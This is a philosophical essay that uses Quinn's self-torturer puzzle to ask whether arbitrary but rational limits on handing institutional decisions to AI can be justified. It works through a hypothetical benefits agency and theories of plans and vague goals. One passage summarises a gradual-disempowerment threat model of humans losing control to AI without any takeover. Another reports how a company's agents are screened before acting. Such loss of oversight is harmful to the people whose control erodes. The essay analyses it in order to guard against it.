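# Arbitrary but rational limits on delegating decisions to AI

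## The self-torturer and the step-by-step handover of decisions to AI

An institution delegates a decision to AI when a computer system's output takes effect in place of an official's or employee's judgement. Most institutions do this in stages. They hand over one kind of case, or one share of the caseload, look at the savings and then consider the next share. Each of these small transfers is a delegation step, and each may be worth taking on its own. The worry is that a series of such steps can end at a point the institution would have refused if offered the whole series at the start.

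Philosophers have argued about this structure, mostly without AI in mind, since 1990, when Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* introduced their standard example. Quinn imagined a person who earns money for each imperceptible increase in an electric current through their body and can never turn the current down. What this person should do, and why, bears on whether an institution can have good reason to fix a limit on AI, such as a kind of decision that only people may make, when nobody can show that the limit belongs exactly there.

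### Quinn's case

The self-torturer wears a device with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. The difference in pain between neighbouring settings is too small to feel. The dial starts at 0, and each week he may stay where he is or move up one setting, which earns him $10,000. He may never move down. At the start of each week, he can freely try out and compare different settings before the dial returns to its previous position. White (2015) calculates in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that he would earn $10 million by reaching 1,000. At one step a week, that would take a little over nineteen years. White also points out that the pain at 1,000 need not be especially intense at any one moment to ruin a life, because it never stops.

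The conditions rule out the easy answers. He can try the high settings before committing to any of them, so he can't plead ignorance of what they are like. Each move up is permanent, so he can't collect the money and then come back down. He doesn't lack willpower either. Quinn wrote that "no inability stands in his way", and Portmore quotes this line among the puzzle's assumptions in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*

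Now compare setting 301 with setting 300. He feels no worse at 301 and is $10,000 richer, so he prefers it. The same holds for every neighbouring pair: for every n from 0 to 999, he prefers n+1 to n. But he would also hand back the entire $10 million to be rid of the pain at 1,000, so he prefers 0 to 1,000. If A ≻ B stands for "he prefers A to B", his preferences look like this:

1,000 ≻ 999 ≻ … ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 0 ≻ 1,000

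The self-torturer's preferences are cyclic because he prefers each option to the one before it but prefers the first to the last. They violate transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Since he prefers each option to the one before it, transitivity would require him to prefer option 1,000 to option 0. Standard decision theory represents a rational person's preferences by assigning each option a number, called its utility, that is higher for preferred options. No such numbers can represent his preferences, because the utility of option 1,000 would have to be both higher and lower than the utility of option 0.

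Quinn didn't think anything was wrong with the self-torturer, whose preferences do look ordinary individually. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, observe that most people prefer more money to less and that most would not accept any sum for prolonged torture. Those two preferences are enough to produce the loop. Quinn also assumed an instrumental view of rationality, on which reason is a means of satisfying a person's preferences, whatever they are, and not a source of them. On that view, as Portmore explains, advising the self-torturer to acquire better preferences doesn't answer the question of how he should act on the ones he has. Some decision theorists still deny that the preferences are rational.

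Quinn also says that no experiment would identify a first setting that the self-torturer likes less than 0, or a first setting at which his comparison with 0 becomes unclear. This part of Quinn's description is less famous but matters at least as much for institutions. The self-torturer can be confident that a few steps are worth the money and that 1,000 is a disaster, but the region in between has no sharp boundary on either side. Wherever he stops in that region, neighbouring settings will look just as good.

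The same pattern turns up in daily life. Portmore mentions a smoker who, for each possible last cigarette, would rather quit after it than before it, but would still rather quit now than never. Portmore also describes a government official deciding how many citizens to order to cut their carbon emissions. She always prefers ordering n people to ordering n+1, since one person's emissions make no real difference, but she prefers ordering everyone to ordering no one.

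Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, distinguishes the self-torturer's case from the money pump, a better-known argument against cyclic preferences. In a money pump, a trader charges someone a small fee for each swap to a preferred option until they hold what they started with, minus the fees. The self-torturer has a different problem. He can end up stuck because, as Andreou notes, he can't get back to 0 at any price.

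Everyone can see that, broadly, the self-torturer should advance for a while, take a good deal of money and stop before the pain gets bad. White distinguishes that practical advice from two harder questions. If the self-torturer goes all the way to 1,000, and every step made sense, what was his mistake? And if he stops at 300, how can it be rational to turn down $10,000 to avoid a change he won't feel? Quinn's answer was that the self-torturer should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it.

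The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that someone with such preferences simply acts on them, and need not be irrational to end up where he does. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that this leaves out the self-torturer's attitude to the series as a whole. If he had to make one choice among all the settings, he would never choose the last. That seems right, and it is the part of the puzzle an institution is most likely to recognise.

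### Why no single step need be a mistake

Tenenbaum and Raffman use the case of a man named Barry to test whether one of the thousand steps must be a bad bargain. Barry has the self-torturer's preferences, but his pain comes from a chronic back condition. His back now hurts as much as the device would at some setting where the self-torturer might stop. Researchers offer him $100,000, the same amount the self-torturer gets for each step in their version, to take one injection of a drug called VitA in a study of vitamin absorption. The injection will make his back worse by an amount he can't detect. Barry knows that a long course of injections would cause so much pain that he would give back all the money to escape it. But the researchers are trustworthy and want to give him only one.

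Surely Barry may accept a large sum for an undetectable worsening of his pain, and arguably he should. The self-torturer faces the same exchange at that level of pain, so if the step were a bad bargain in itself, it would be a bad bargain for Barry too.

Tenenbaum and Raffman turn this into a condition on any solution, which they call non-segmentation. Under this condition, one may take any single step offered in isolation but must stop before the end when facing the whole series. White accepts the condition and thinks that rejecting it means denying that there is a puzzle. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, orthodox decision theory can't meet the condition because it can't treat the isolated choice differently from the same choice inside a series, so its verdict on one or the other will be counterintuitive.

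They add a variant in which the self-torturer has amnesia. At every stage he has forgotten the earlier ones, thinks his pain comes from an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect another offer. He accepts each time and ends in agony, but he seems unlucky rather than unreasonable. A self-torturer who remembers everything and accepts the same offers does seem unreasonable. So what he knows about the series must make the difference, but it isn't obvious how. The prospect of further offers seems a poor reason to refuse this one when he will be free to refuse those too.

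### A benefits agency

Imagine a benefits agency whose trained officers decide every claim. It can hand its claims to an AI system in 100 steps of 1%, each saving $1 million a year. As the work shrinks, officers leave, and they are hard to replace because the skill takes years of casework to learn, and after enough steps little casework is left.

When the system makes 40% of decisions, the directors prefer to move to 41%, because the step saves another million dollars a year and removes only a few officers, whose absence nobody outside the agency will notice. They would also prefer the next step at 41%, and at 87%. At 100%, the agency saves $100 million a year but employs nobody who could tell that the system had begun to misread some class of claimants, or who could take over if the supplier withdrew. Suppose the directors would give up the whole $100 million to have their officers back.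 Then they prefer each level to the one below it but also prefer 0% to 100%, so their preferences form a loop, as the self-torturer's do.

That last preference is an assumption. If an agency prefers full automation to none, its preferences don't form a loop, and Quinn's puzzle gives it no reason to stop.

| Quinn's case | The benefits agency | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 moves, $10,000 for each | 100 steps, $1 million a year for each | Close, though the agency's saving recurs |
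| Neighbouring settings feel the same | One step makes little or no visible difference to the service | Fair |
| He prefers 0 to 1,000 | The directors prefer 0% to 100% | By stipulation |
| No way back | Trained officers are hard to replace | Partial: rebuilding is slow and expensive, not impossible |
| Free trials of the settings | Trials of the software only | Poor |
| One person chooses, pays and suffers | Many people choose, and claimants bear the errors | Poor |
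| The device never changes | The AI system keeps changing | Poor |

An auditor could perhaps measure the harm from a single step in handing decisions to AI, whereas the self-torturer feels no difference from a single step. This weakens the comparison less than it might seem to. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that the puzzle remains even if each step makes a slight, noticeable difference, provided each payment is worth the harm of its step but the total payment is not worth the total harm.

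Barry's counterpart here is a second agency that has automated nothing but has lost as many officers to an early-retirement scheme as the first would lose by step 40. A one-off law lets it automate 1% of its claims and forbids any more. It may well accept the 1%. So if the first agency stops at 40%, it can't defend stopping by claiming that the forty-first step is a bad one.

The missing free trials are a more serious difference. The agency can run the system on last year's claims and compare the results with its officers' decisions, but it can't try a week without experienced officers and then go back. So it knows less than the self-torturer about where the series leads, and it might pass the point of regret without realising. That is a good reason for caution, but Quinn deliberately removed it from his case. A limit that rests only on ignorance loses its support once somebody finds out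 what full automation is like, and the puzzle is whether a limit could be rational even for an agency that knew.

Quinn's chooser is also a single person with a single memory. The agency has a succession of directors, who answer to a ministry and, above it, a legislature. A director who arrives at 40% treats that level as normal, judges one or two further steps on their merits and leaves. The agency may therefore come to resemble the amnesiac, even if each director acts reasonably on what he or she knows. The self-torturer also weighs his own pain against his own money, whereas the directors save public money and the claimants live with the wrong decisions. This strengthens the moral case for stopping early, though for a reason unrelated to loops.

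Another difference is that AI systems change over time, while setting 300 on the dial will hurt exactly as much next year as it does now. Having one system handle 60% of claims is not the same as having its successor handle 60%, and could be better than having its predecessor handle 30%. A limit on delegation can therefore go out of date in a way that a stopping point on the dial can't. A real agency would presumably also begin with its simplest claims, so later steps would be riskier than early ones and give it an ordinary reason to stop. The invented agency's steps are equal in order to exclude that reason.

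### Delegation across a society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a version of the same worry at a much larger scale. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that incremental improvements in AI could cause an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover or a coordinated bid for power by AI systems. They reason that the economy, culture and the state have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people's labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour, people's leverage weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has less reason to give its citizens a voice. Losses in one domain also lead to losses in the others, since companies that gain economic power can use it to shape policy and public opinion.

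Two of the incentives they describe complicate the agency example. The first is competition. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that cede control to AI, and possibly to go out of business. The self-torturer gives up only $10,000 by refusing a step, but a firm that refuses may not survive long enough to benefit from stopping. A benefits agency does not compete for claimants, although a finance ministry that compares it with cheaper agencies might put similar pressure on it.

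They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take over the task. Good recruits would stop applying to the agency at step 20 because they foresee step 60, so the agency would start losing its ability to reverse the handover before it reached step 60.

Quinn's puzzle is only partly like the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. His self-torturer sees the whole series and chooses every step, whereas in their account many actors each choose a small part, and a society could lose control this way even if nobody in it had cyclic preferences. If so, a sensible limit inside one institution would not be enough. Their thesis is also a contested forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including theirs, over the mechanisms they rely on.

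Delegation has moved fast in at least one measured case. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic estimated, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A Reuters report published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting figure as 1% in March, on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Counting from February, Claude's share rose by roughly one percentage point a week, which coincidentally matches the self-torturer's pace of one step a week.

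According to the same report, AI worked with people on more than 90% of the research and was fully autonomous in none of it. About 30,000 AI agents worked on the company's main internal platform at any one time. A screening process checked every action before it took effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A billion a month is around 370 a second, too many for people to read one by one.

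These figures establish speed but not a loop, since they give no evidence that Anthropic would rather return to where it was in February, or that it couldn't if it wanted to. However, Anthropic writes in its post that it would expect the numbers to shift if there were coordination on the pace of frontier development, which fits the point about competition.

### What "arbitrary" means, and two forms a limit can take

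Suppose the benefits agency stops at 40%. A finance ministry official asks why it didn't stop at 41%, and nobody has an answer. The official concludes that the limit is arbitrary.

The official is right that the line's exact place is arbitrary. The agency has good reason to draw a line somewhere in that region but no reason to prefer 40 to 41. Similarly, the best advice about where the self-torturer should plan to stop may be, as White puts it, to pick a setting "more or less at random" within some acceptable range. Voting ages are arbitrary in the same way. Nobody believes that political judgement arrives on an eighteenth birthday, but few people conclude that there should be no voting age.

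A line can also be arbitrary because there is no reason behind it. If the agency reserved for its officers every claim that arrived on a Tuesday, it could change the day to Wednesday or abolish the rule, and nothing would be lost. Abolishing the 40% line, however, may lose everything the directors wanted to keep. The official's question shows only that moving it to 41% would lose next to nothing.

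The distinction doesn't justify every limit. "It had to go somewhere" is no reason to set a limit at 3% or 97% if those points are clearly outside the range where stopping makes sense. It also doesn't explain why the agency should hold to 40% when it is offered 41% and everyone agrees that 41% would be fine.

Limits also differ in whether applying them takes judgement. A bright-line rule is one that people can check without judging the merits of each case. For example, checking "Officers decide at least 60% of claims" takes only a count. A standard, such as "keep meaningful human control", is a rule that people must apply by judgement. People call the bright-line rule arbitrary because it contains a number, a criticism the standard appears to avoid.

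But the blurred region is still there, and whoever applies the standard has to deal with it. If the directors apply it one step at a time, comparing 41% with 40%, they will correctly find that human control is about as meaningful as before, and they can repeat that finding a hundred times. They could instead look at the whole series and declare at some point that it has gone far enough. But they would have to do so at a particular step, and the official from the finance ministry could ask why it wasn't the next one.

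## Choosing a stopping point in advance and keeping to it

The directors could avoid an argument at every step by deciding where to stop before they take the first step. Quinn recommended this to the self-torturer, and White calls it the standard approach to the puzzle. Every week the self-torturer faces the same considerations, and they always favour moving up. But if he has decided to stop at 300, then at 300 he has a consideration against moving up that he didn't have at 299.

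Anyone who defends this approach must give a sensible method for choosing the stopping point and explain why the self-torturer should still stop there even though he would now rather go on. White thinks most of the philosophical difficulty lies in the explanation, because we normally expect people to revise a plan once a revision would obviously serve them better. For an institution, the method matters too, because someone will eventually ask how it chose the stopping point.

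### Finding a place to stop

The self-torturer's preferences form a loop, so for every setting there is another he prefers. Any method of choosing a setting therefore has to leave out some of his comparisons between them.

In 1996 the philosopher Erik Carlson proposed ignoring comparisons with higher settings. As White presents the proposal, the self-torturer should plan to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. If he can make all the comparisons, such a setting must exist, because he prefers 1 to 0, the only setting below it. It must also be lower than 1,000, since he does not prefer 1,000 to every lower setting.

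Suppose the answer is 300. The self-torturer would still prefer 301 to 300, but to reach 301 he would have to pass some lower setting, perhaps 0 or 40, that he prefers to 301. The one exception Carlson allows is when the self-torturer is exactly indifferent between 300 and some higher setting, in which case he may plan to stop at either.

In White's monetary version of the test, the self-torturer can ask whether the extra pain at any setting j, compared with a lower setting i, is worth $10,000 × (j − i). Each week he is tempted to ask this only about neighbouring settings, and the answer is always yes. Carlson's rule requires him to ask it about every setting he has passed.

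The self-torturer can't make all those comparisons, however, because some of them are unclear in Quinn's case. Carlson therefore borrows Quinn's "filtered" series, which contains only settings at regular intervals, such as White's example of 0, 50, 100, 150 and so on up to 1,000. The self-torturer may find that he clearly prefers 300 to every earlier member of this series, but clearly prefers some earlier member to 350. He should use the most closely spaced series that gives him such a clear reversal, and plan to stop at the highest setting in it that he prefers to all the earlier ones.

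The benefits agency can do the same. Suppose its directors are sure that a jump of up to 30 steps is worth the money, wherever it starts, and sure that a jump of 40 steps or more is not. They can't say whether a jump of 31 to 39 steps is worth it. These preferences are tighter than the ones that led the agency to stop at 40%, and simpler than any real board's, but they let us work through the method.

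The directors first compare every tenth step from 0. They prefer 30% to 0%, 10% and 20%, but they reject 40% because $40 million a year doesn't make up for all the officers they would lose by going from 0% to 40%. So they set the limit at 30%. If they had started the series at 5 instead, they would have set the limit at 35%, because they prefer 35% to 5%, 15% and 25%, but prefer 5% to 45%.

| Levels in the series | Highest level the directors prefer to all earlier ones | Next level, which they reject |
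|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 … | 30% | 40% |
| 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 … | 35% | 45% |
| 9, 19, 29, 39, 49 … | 39% | 49% |
| 0, 20, 40 … | 20% | 40% |

Carlson asks for the most closely spaced series that works because, as the last row shows, a coarser one can stop the agency well short of savings that its directors clearly think worthwhile. For these directors, that series is every tenth step, since any closer series would include one of the nine levels that they can't compare with the starting point.

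One could fairly object that a series starting at 5 or 9 is a trick, because the agency really does start at 0, as does White's own illustration. But if the series starts at 0, the limit of 30% depends on the directors being sure about jumps of 30 steps and unsure about jumps of 31. If they were sure about jumps of up to 33, the closest workable spacing from 0 would be every eighth step, and the limit would be 32%. Nobody's confidence has such an exact cutoff, including in Quinn's case.

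So the method lets the directors only partly answer the finance ministry's official. They can explain why their limit is somewhere in the thirties rather than at 60%, but their only reason for choosing 30% over 32% or 35% is the series they happened to use. For choosing the exact figure, drawing a number from the same range by lot would have worked just as well.

### Why the plan should still count

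Carlson left open why the self-torturer should carry out the plan, but Quinn did give a reason. He held that a reasonable strategy still binds a person who correctly foresaw all the later facts when adopting it, including facts about what they would prefer. The self-torturer knew from the beginning that at 300 he would want to move to 301, so when he does want to, he has learned nothing that he hadn't already taken into account. White reads Quinn as allowing a change of plan only when there is new information.

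Quinn held that past decisions have authority over some later choices. This departs from the usual view of instrumental rationality, on which people choose whichever remaining option they now prefer.

Suppose the agency's directors set a limit of 30% in their first year, knowing that step 31 would save a million dollars and remove only a few officers. Three years later the official points out the same facts. He is right, but the directors knew them when they set the limit, so on Quinn's principle he would need new information to justify raising it.

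Quinn's principle specifies when a strategy is binding but gives the self-torturer little reason to care. He can agree that he foresaw everything and still ask why that means he should give up $10,000.

The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a reason, based on regret, for keeping to a resolution. According to lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, his no-regret condition is met when, at the plan's end, you would be glad if you had stuck with your resolution and would regret it if you hadn't. The notes contrast this with a stronger view, on which all that counts is how you ranked your options when you formed the resolution. The notes' objection is that this view makes a person too much like a machine locked into its plan.

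In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) describes someone who wants to work after dinner. She can do so after one glass of wine but not after two, so she adopts a policy of having only one. When offered the second glass, however, she briefly values having two, just this once. Bratman argues that plans and policies help people coordinate their activities over time and with each other, but only if people don't keep abandoning them. This creates a presumption in favour of the earlier policy, so anyone who wants to depart from it bears the burden of proof.

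He doesn't want the presumption to be any stronger. Normally a clear present preference for something else overrides it, and he calls sticking to the policy regardless "policy worship". The dinner case is different because the drinker knows that later in the evening she will wish she had stopped at one glass, so what she wants at the table no longer has the authority to override her policy.

An important difference between the drinker and the self-torturer is that her ranking changes and then changes back, while his preferences never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats preference reversals like hers separately from Quinn's puzzle. A person who means to save for retirement, but prefers one more indulgence each time a chance to save comes up, has preferences that reverse as the temptation gets close. If the self-torturer moves to 301 and stays there,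 he will still prefer 301 to 300 and will have the extra $10,000, so it's hard to see what he would regret.

Bratman therefore needs the self-torturer to expect something worse than 301. He argues that if the self-torturer gives up his plan at the chosen setting, he can reasonably expect to slide all the way to 1,000. The original decision was his "best shot at playing the game without going all the way", in a phrase that Tenenbaum and Raffman quote. Whether the regret is real depends on whether that expectation is right. Whether crossing one limit leads to crossing the next is partly a question of fact, and the answer may be different for an institution than for a person.

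Bratman also has an argument that doesn't involve regret. He thinks that when a person's attitudes conflict, some count more than others in settling where the person stands, largely because they help organise the person's life over time. The one-glass policy governs many dinners, whereas valuing a second glass this once governs only the next few minutes, so the policy counts more in settling where the drinker stands.

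This seems to help the self-torturer little, because he prefers the next setting at every setting, all his life, and that preference is as settled as his plan. It might do more for the agency, whose written policy can more plausibly be said to represent it than one director's enthusiasm for one step. Bratman leaves open whether either argument extends to the shared policy of a group or institution.

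Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defended a firmer position called resolute choice, which means keeping to a reasonable earlier plan even though one would now prefer to depart from it. Williamson's *Managing Temptation* (2024) shows that the name covers two different views. In Williamson's example, a writer has thirty days to finish a paper and plans to play a video game for ten days and then stop, but each day prefers one more day of the game to a day of writing.

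Gauthier holds that rationality is mainly a matter of which plans we adopt. If the plan was rational, playing on day 11 is wrong because the plan excludes it, whatever the writer would like that morning. McClennen holds that rational planners also want to be steadfast, and that this goal shapes what they prefer at each moment. On his account, by day 11 the writer prefers to stop, all things considered, so the plan and the preference no longer conflict.

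McClennen's view resolves the conflict by giving the self-torturer a third concern besides money and pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman think a solution should explain what he ought to do given that he cares only about those two things. An actual agency may well have the third concern, since it may want people to see that it keeps to its policies, but then its preferences aren't the ones that make Quinn's case a puzzle.

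In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) seeks a general account of how a person's aim determines their reasons, without changing the person's preferences. According to the summary in MacIntosh (2022), he takes the aim to be that one's life go as well as possible, and holds that the right way to deliberate is whichever way best achieves that. Rational people therefore needn't test each action directly against the aim. But Gauthier adds that they can't rationally carry out an intention if they expect that doing so will leave them worse off than if they had never formed it.

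If the self-torturer would have gone to 1,000 without a plan, then stopping at 300 as planned easily meets Gauthier's restriction. But suppose he would have stopped at 310 anyway. Then carrying out the plan leaves him $100,000 poorer, in exchange for a difference in pain that he may not be able to feel, and under Gauthier's restriction he seems free to abandon the plan. So Gauthier's answer, like Bratman's appeal to regret, depends on what the self-torturer would do without the plan.

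### Planning 25 and stopping at 26

Tenenbaum and Raffman illustrate this weakness with a self-torturer who plans to stop at 25 but, when she gets there, decides to go one setting further and stops for good at 26. She prefers 26 to 0, she can't tell its pain from the pain at 25, and in their version of the case the extra setting earns her $100,000. Defenders of plans seem committed to calling her irrational, but it is hard to say what she did wrong.

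Contrary to Bratman's prediction, she didn't slide to the end. Her stopping wasn't luck, because she knew what every setting was like and had full control of the dial. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that a rational person in her position has good reason to expect to stop before the last setting, since it is plainly unacceptable. Some people may be able to stop only at a setting they fixed beforehand, but that would be a fact about their psychology and wouldn't show that rational people in general must stop where they planned.

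Williamson, by contrast, defends a principle he calls the weak planning perspective. Under this principle, a rational person who makes a plan and later deliberates in exactly the situation it envisaged should carry it out unless some belief or preference has changed. Williamson says he isn't sure how to understand someone who makes a plan but thinks it fine to drop it in the conditions most favourable to carrying it out. He also argues that people with cyclic preferences can escape the money pump only if they can make plans and carry them out. If so, anyone who thinks the self-torturer's preferences are rational is badly placed to reject the principle.

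Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that the self-torturer may make a plan and act on it, but that nothing requires her to make one or forbids her to reconsider it. Their view is therefore incompatible with a requirement to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it.

The best argument against the woman at 26 is probably one that Williamson takes from Andreou and calls holistic choice. A person may depart from a plan for a certain kind of reason only if she could act on that kind of reason consistently and still reach an acceptable outcome. The woman passed 25 because she would get $100,000 for pain she couldn't feel. She has the same reason to continue at 26 and at every later setting, and acting on it consistently would leave her in agony, so it wasn't a good enough reason to pass 25.

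This seems right about her reason but wrong about whether she acted irrationally. She ended at a setting she could sensibly have chosen at the start, and anyone who calls that irrational ought to be able to say what she lost. But if her defence is that one more step made no difference, she is relying on an argument she has to reject a moment later.

She could just stop at 26 without defending it, but the agency's directors can't do that as easily. If they justify going from 30% to 31% by saying that a single step does no harm, the official can quote their own minutes to them when he proposes 32%.

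Planning can still be good advice. White grants that a plan gives the self-torturer a workable way to stay out of trouble. Tenenbaum and Raffman allow that a plan may be prudent for someone who would rather not deliberate at every setting. Williamson adds that people often deliberate best when they step back from individual decisions, and that a habit of not reopening plans leaves fewer occasions for temptation. A board that reviews every step of the handover has a hundred such occasions.

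### When nobody made a plan

White has a different objection, which bears directly on institutions that adopt AI piecemeal. Imagine a self-torturer who makes no plan. He assumes that he will stop before the pain gets too bad, takes the money every week, and finishes at 1,000 wishing he had never started. He has obviously made a mistake, but no principle about when to revise a plan can explain it, because he had no plan to revise.

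A defender of plans can reply that the first man's mistake was failing to plan. White answers by imagining a second man who also makes no plan and trusts himself to stop in time, and who does stop in time. Perhaps we can criticise the second man for not thinking ahead, but he has avoided the main error, the one that put the first man in agony. So failing to plan can't be that error.

White's own solution is that the self-torturer should choose as if he had had a reasonable plan all along. He may move from one setting to the next only if that move could have been a step in a plan that he could rationally have adopted at the start. White generalises this into what he calls the Hypothetical-Plan Rule. It concerns an agent who could have made a plan at some earlier time and who is now considering an action. It applies when five conditions hold:

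- **(a)** At the earlier time, the agent could be confident enough about the coming circumstances and choices to plan rationally for the period.
- **(b)** Some of the plans that the agent could have made then would have been unreasonable, given the alternatives.
- **(c)** The agent knows, or should know, that (a) and (b) are true.
- **(d)** Of the plans that the agent can still complete, every one that includes the action would have been unreasonable to adopt at the earlier time, while at least one that excludes it would have been reasonable.
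- **(e)** No circumstance that would have mattered to the planning has since changed in a way that the agent couldn't reasonably have foreseen.

When all five conditions hold, the agent should not perform the action. White calls this conclusion provisional because an agent may have made conflicting plans at different times and for different periods. If so, the plans covering the longest period take priority, provided they meet conditions (a) to (c).

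Suppose a benefits agency with the same preferences never set a limit, has drifted to 39%, and is now offered step 40. Condition (a) is the most open to dispute. If the supplier's original contract priced all 100 steps, the directors could foresee the whole series. If they bought a tool to sort the post and nobody could have guessed that it would one day decide claims, they couldn't have planned for that at the time, and the rule would apply only from when they could. White allows, however, that a general plan needs less foresight than a detailed one. Directors who couldn't sensibly have fixed a percentage might still have planned to keep enough trained officers to take the work back.

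The other conditions are easier to meet. A plan to automate every claim would have been unreasonable, which satisfies (b). Condition (c) covers what the directors should have known as well as what they did know, so they can't excuse themselves by showing that the subject never came up. At 39%, every plan that included step 40 would have been bad, because the directors clearly prefer 0% to 40% or more. A plan to stop at 39% would have been defensible, at least on the series that started at 9. That satisfies (d). Condition (e) also holds if the technology hasn't changed in a way they couldn't have foreseen.

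So the agency should refuse step 40, even though it never adopted a limit and the step would be worth taking if it were the only one offered. An institution can't justify going too far by saying it had no policy against doing so.

White's detailed procedure for the self-torturer, which he proposes tentatively, is stricter. It builds the filtered series around the setting the self-torturer has already reached. An agency at 29% would look at 9, 19, 29 and 39, find that 39 passes, and move to 30%. There it would look at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, find that neither 40 nor anything higher passes, and stop. The gap between 30% and 39% again comes from the choice of series.

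White may seem to commit the sunk-cost fallacy, since he has the self-torturer treat settings he can never return to as relevant to what he does next. He replies with a case about a promise. You have promised to bring home some milk. It isn't urgent, and if the shop on your way happened to close early, that would excuse you. But if you miss the shop because you went to the pub with friends, you ought to walk the extra distance to the late-night market. Going to the pub wasn't wrong, and being far from the nearest open shop is normally a good excuse. But you can't defend going to the pub and then going home without the milk, and you have to answer for that whole sequence because you could see at the start what it would involve.

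In the same way, White argues, a self-torturer who moves from 399 to 400 is also completing a move from 0 to 400, and he should be able to defend that. An agency at 60% might argue that it has to automate the next batch of claims because it no longer has the officers to decide them. The shortage is real, but the agency knowingly produced it, one step at a time. A director who joined at 58% could fairly say that he didn't take the agency there from 0, but the agency itself did make the whole move.

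The rule helps an institution much less if it is already well past any reasonable stopping point. Condition (d) requires at least one reasonable plan that the agent can still complete, and at 70% there may be none, unless the agency can afford to rebuild its staff. White suggests extending the rule to such cases by having the agent choose the course that would have been the least unreasonable plan. Suppose someone will get a reward only if he does a pointless task on both Saturday and Sunday, and he skips Saturday. Planning to skip both days would have been less unreasonable than planning to do the task only on Sunday, so he should skip Sunday too.

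Sometimes, though, nobody can rank the remaining plans. White doubts that planning to stop at 998 would have been any better or worse than planning to stop at 999. He concludes that in such cases the original starting point no longer matters, but that the rule might still apply from a later one. That could be dangerous for the agency. Its directors are sure that any jump of up to 30 steps is worth the money, so if they treat 70% as a new starting point, they can reasonably plan to go to 100%. Real directors might value their last few officers more highly than these invented ones do, and stop. But the rule doesn't guarantee this, even though an agency that has drifted a long way most needs to be stopped.

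Under White's rule, even an actual limit constrains very little. Suppose the agency set a cautious limit of 25% and has now reached it. The rule permits going to 26%, because a reasonable plan could have included that step. White thinks that defenders of plans mistakenly treat the earlier decision as binding, when only the comparisons that made it reasonable are binding. By this rule, the woman who planned to stop at 25 and stopped at 26 did nothing unreasonable, and the directors can likewise keep going until they reach the highest limit they could reasonably have planned. If they want to stay at 25%, they need a reason for keeping to the number they chose, in addition to their reasons for choosing a number in that region.

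## Goals with no exact point of success and the acceptable range

Tenenbaum and Raffman don't give such a reason, because they don't think the self-torturer needs a number. They think going all the way to 1,000 is irrational, even though none of the thousand moves that take him there has to be irrational.

They reach this view by looking at ordinary goals. A vague project is a goal that someone pursues through many acts over time, with no exact point of success and no single necessary act. Their main example is writing a book, but they think most goals people have are vague in this way, even baking a cake.

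### Writing a book

Suppose you are writing a book. Nobody can say exactly how good it has to be or how long you may reasonably take. Finishing it will take many half hours of work, but you could skip any one of them and still finish. Often you would rather do something else, since that half hour is so unlikely to matter. If you gave in every time, you would never finish the book, even though you would rather work at every opportunity than not write it at all.

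These preferences have the same structure as the self-torturer's. Taking one more break always looks better than not taking it, but finishing the book with no breaks looks better than taking breaks and never finishing it.

You might be reading a newspaper on the porch one Sunday afternoon. You consider reading one more article, but you go back to work, purely because you have a book to write. After finishing the book, you realise that you could have read the article and still finished. Tenenbaum and Raffman say that you probably won't regret your choice, and that you needn't. Going back to work was reasonable even though it made no difference to whether you finished the book.

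Philosophers traditionally count an act as a means to a goal if it is necessary or sufficient for the goal. For someone writing a book, an hour's typing on a Sunday is neither. Tenenbaum and Raffman call it a general means, because the writer has to do enough of this sort of thing but no particular instance of it. They contrast the writer with someone who wants to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven shops. He can ignore any one of them, but if he walks past six, he has to stop at the seventh. The writer never reaches a point where she must type or lose the book.

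They therefore assess what you do from two perspectives. From the momentary perspective, which they call "punctate", you consider what you could do now and what each option would contribute on its own. From the extended perspective, you consider whether your actions over the whole period add up to an acceptable book without doing undue damage to your other projects. The only requirement from the extended perspective is to do enough, which doesn't determine what you should do at four o'clock on Sunday. But you could never meet that requirement if you always had to do what you preferred at the moment, so you must also be permitted to work on the book at moments when you would rather not.

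In a 2023 Philosophical Inquiries symposium on his later work, Tenenbaum adds that settling for enough is the rational ideal here, not a concession to limited brainpower, because a person with several such goals can't maximise.

Someone who chooses to read one more article every time for twenty years has failed to take the necessary means to her own goal. This is plainly irrational, even though she didn't fail on any particular day. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality", in which a pattern of acts is irrational although no single act in it is. They say this requires no new principle, because the familiar requirement to take the necessary means to your ends applies to a stretch of time as well as to a moment.

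### Money, pain and the range between them

The self-torturer has two vague projects, to make enough money and to live a life relatively free of pain. Refusing a payment is a general means to the second. If that were his only project, he would be permitted to refuse every payment, including the first. But he would not make enough money if he stopped at setting 0 or 1, so he is permitted to refuse only at later settings. He must also use that permission before the pain gets too bad. The acceptable range lies between these limits and consists of the stopping points that are good enough given all his goals. Because his goals are vague, the range has no sharp edges.

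A project gives this kind of permission only when it is what Tenenbaum and Raffman call "generally implicated" in the choice. In the self-torturer's case, the relevant type of act is refusing a payment, and the definition has four conditions:

- He will have several occasions to perform an act of this type.
- If he never performs one, the project will fail.
- No particular act of this type is necessary or sufficient for the project, or at least he couldn't know that it was.
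- He knows that the first three conditions hold.

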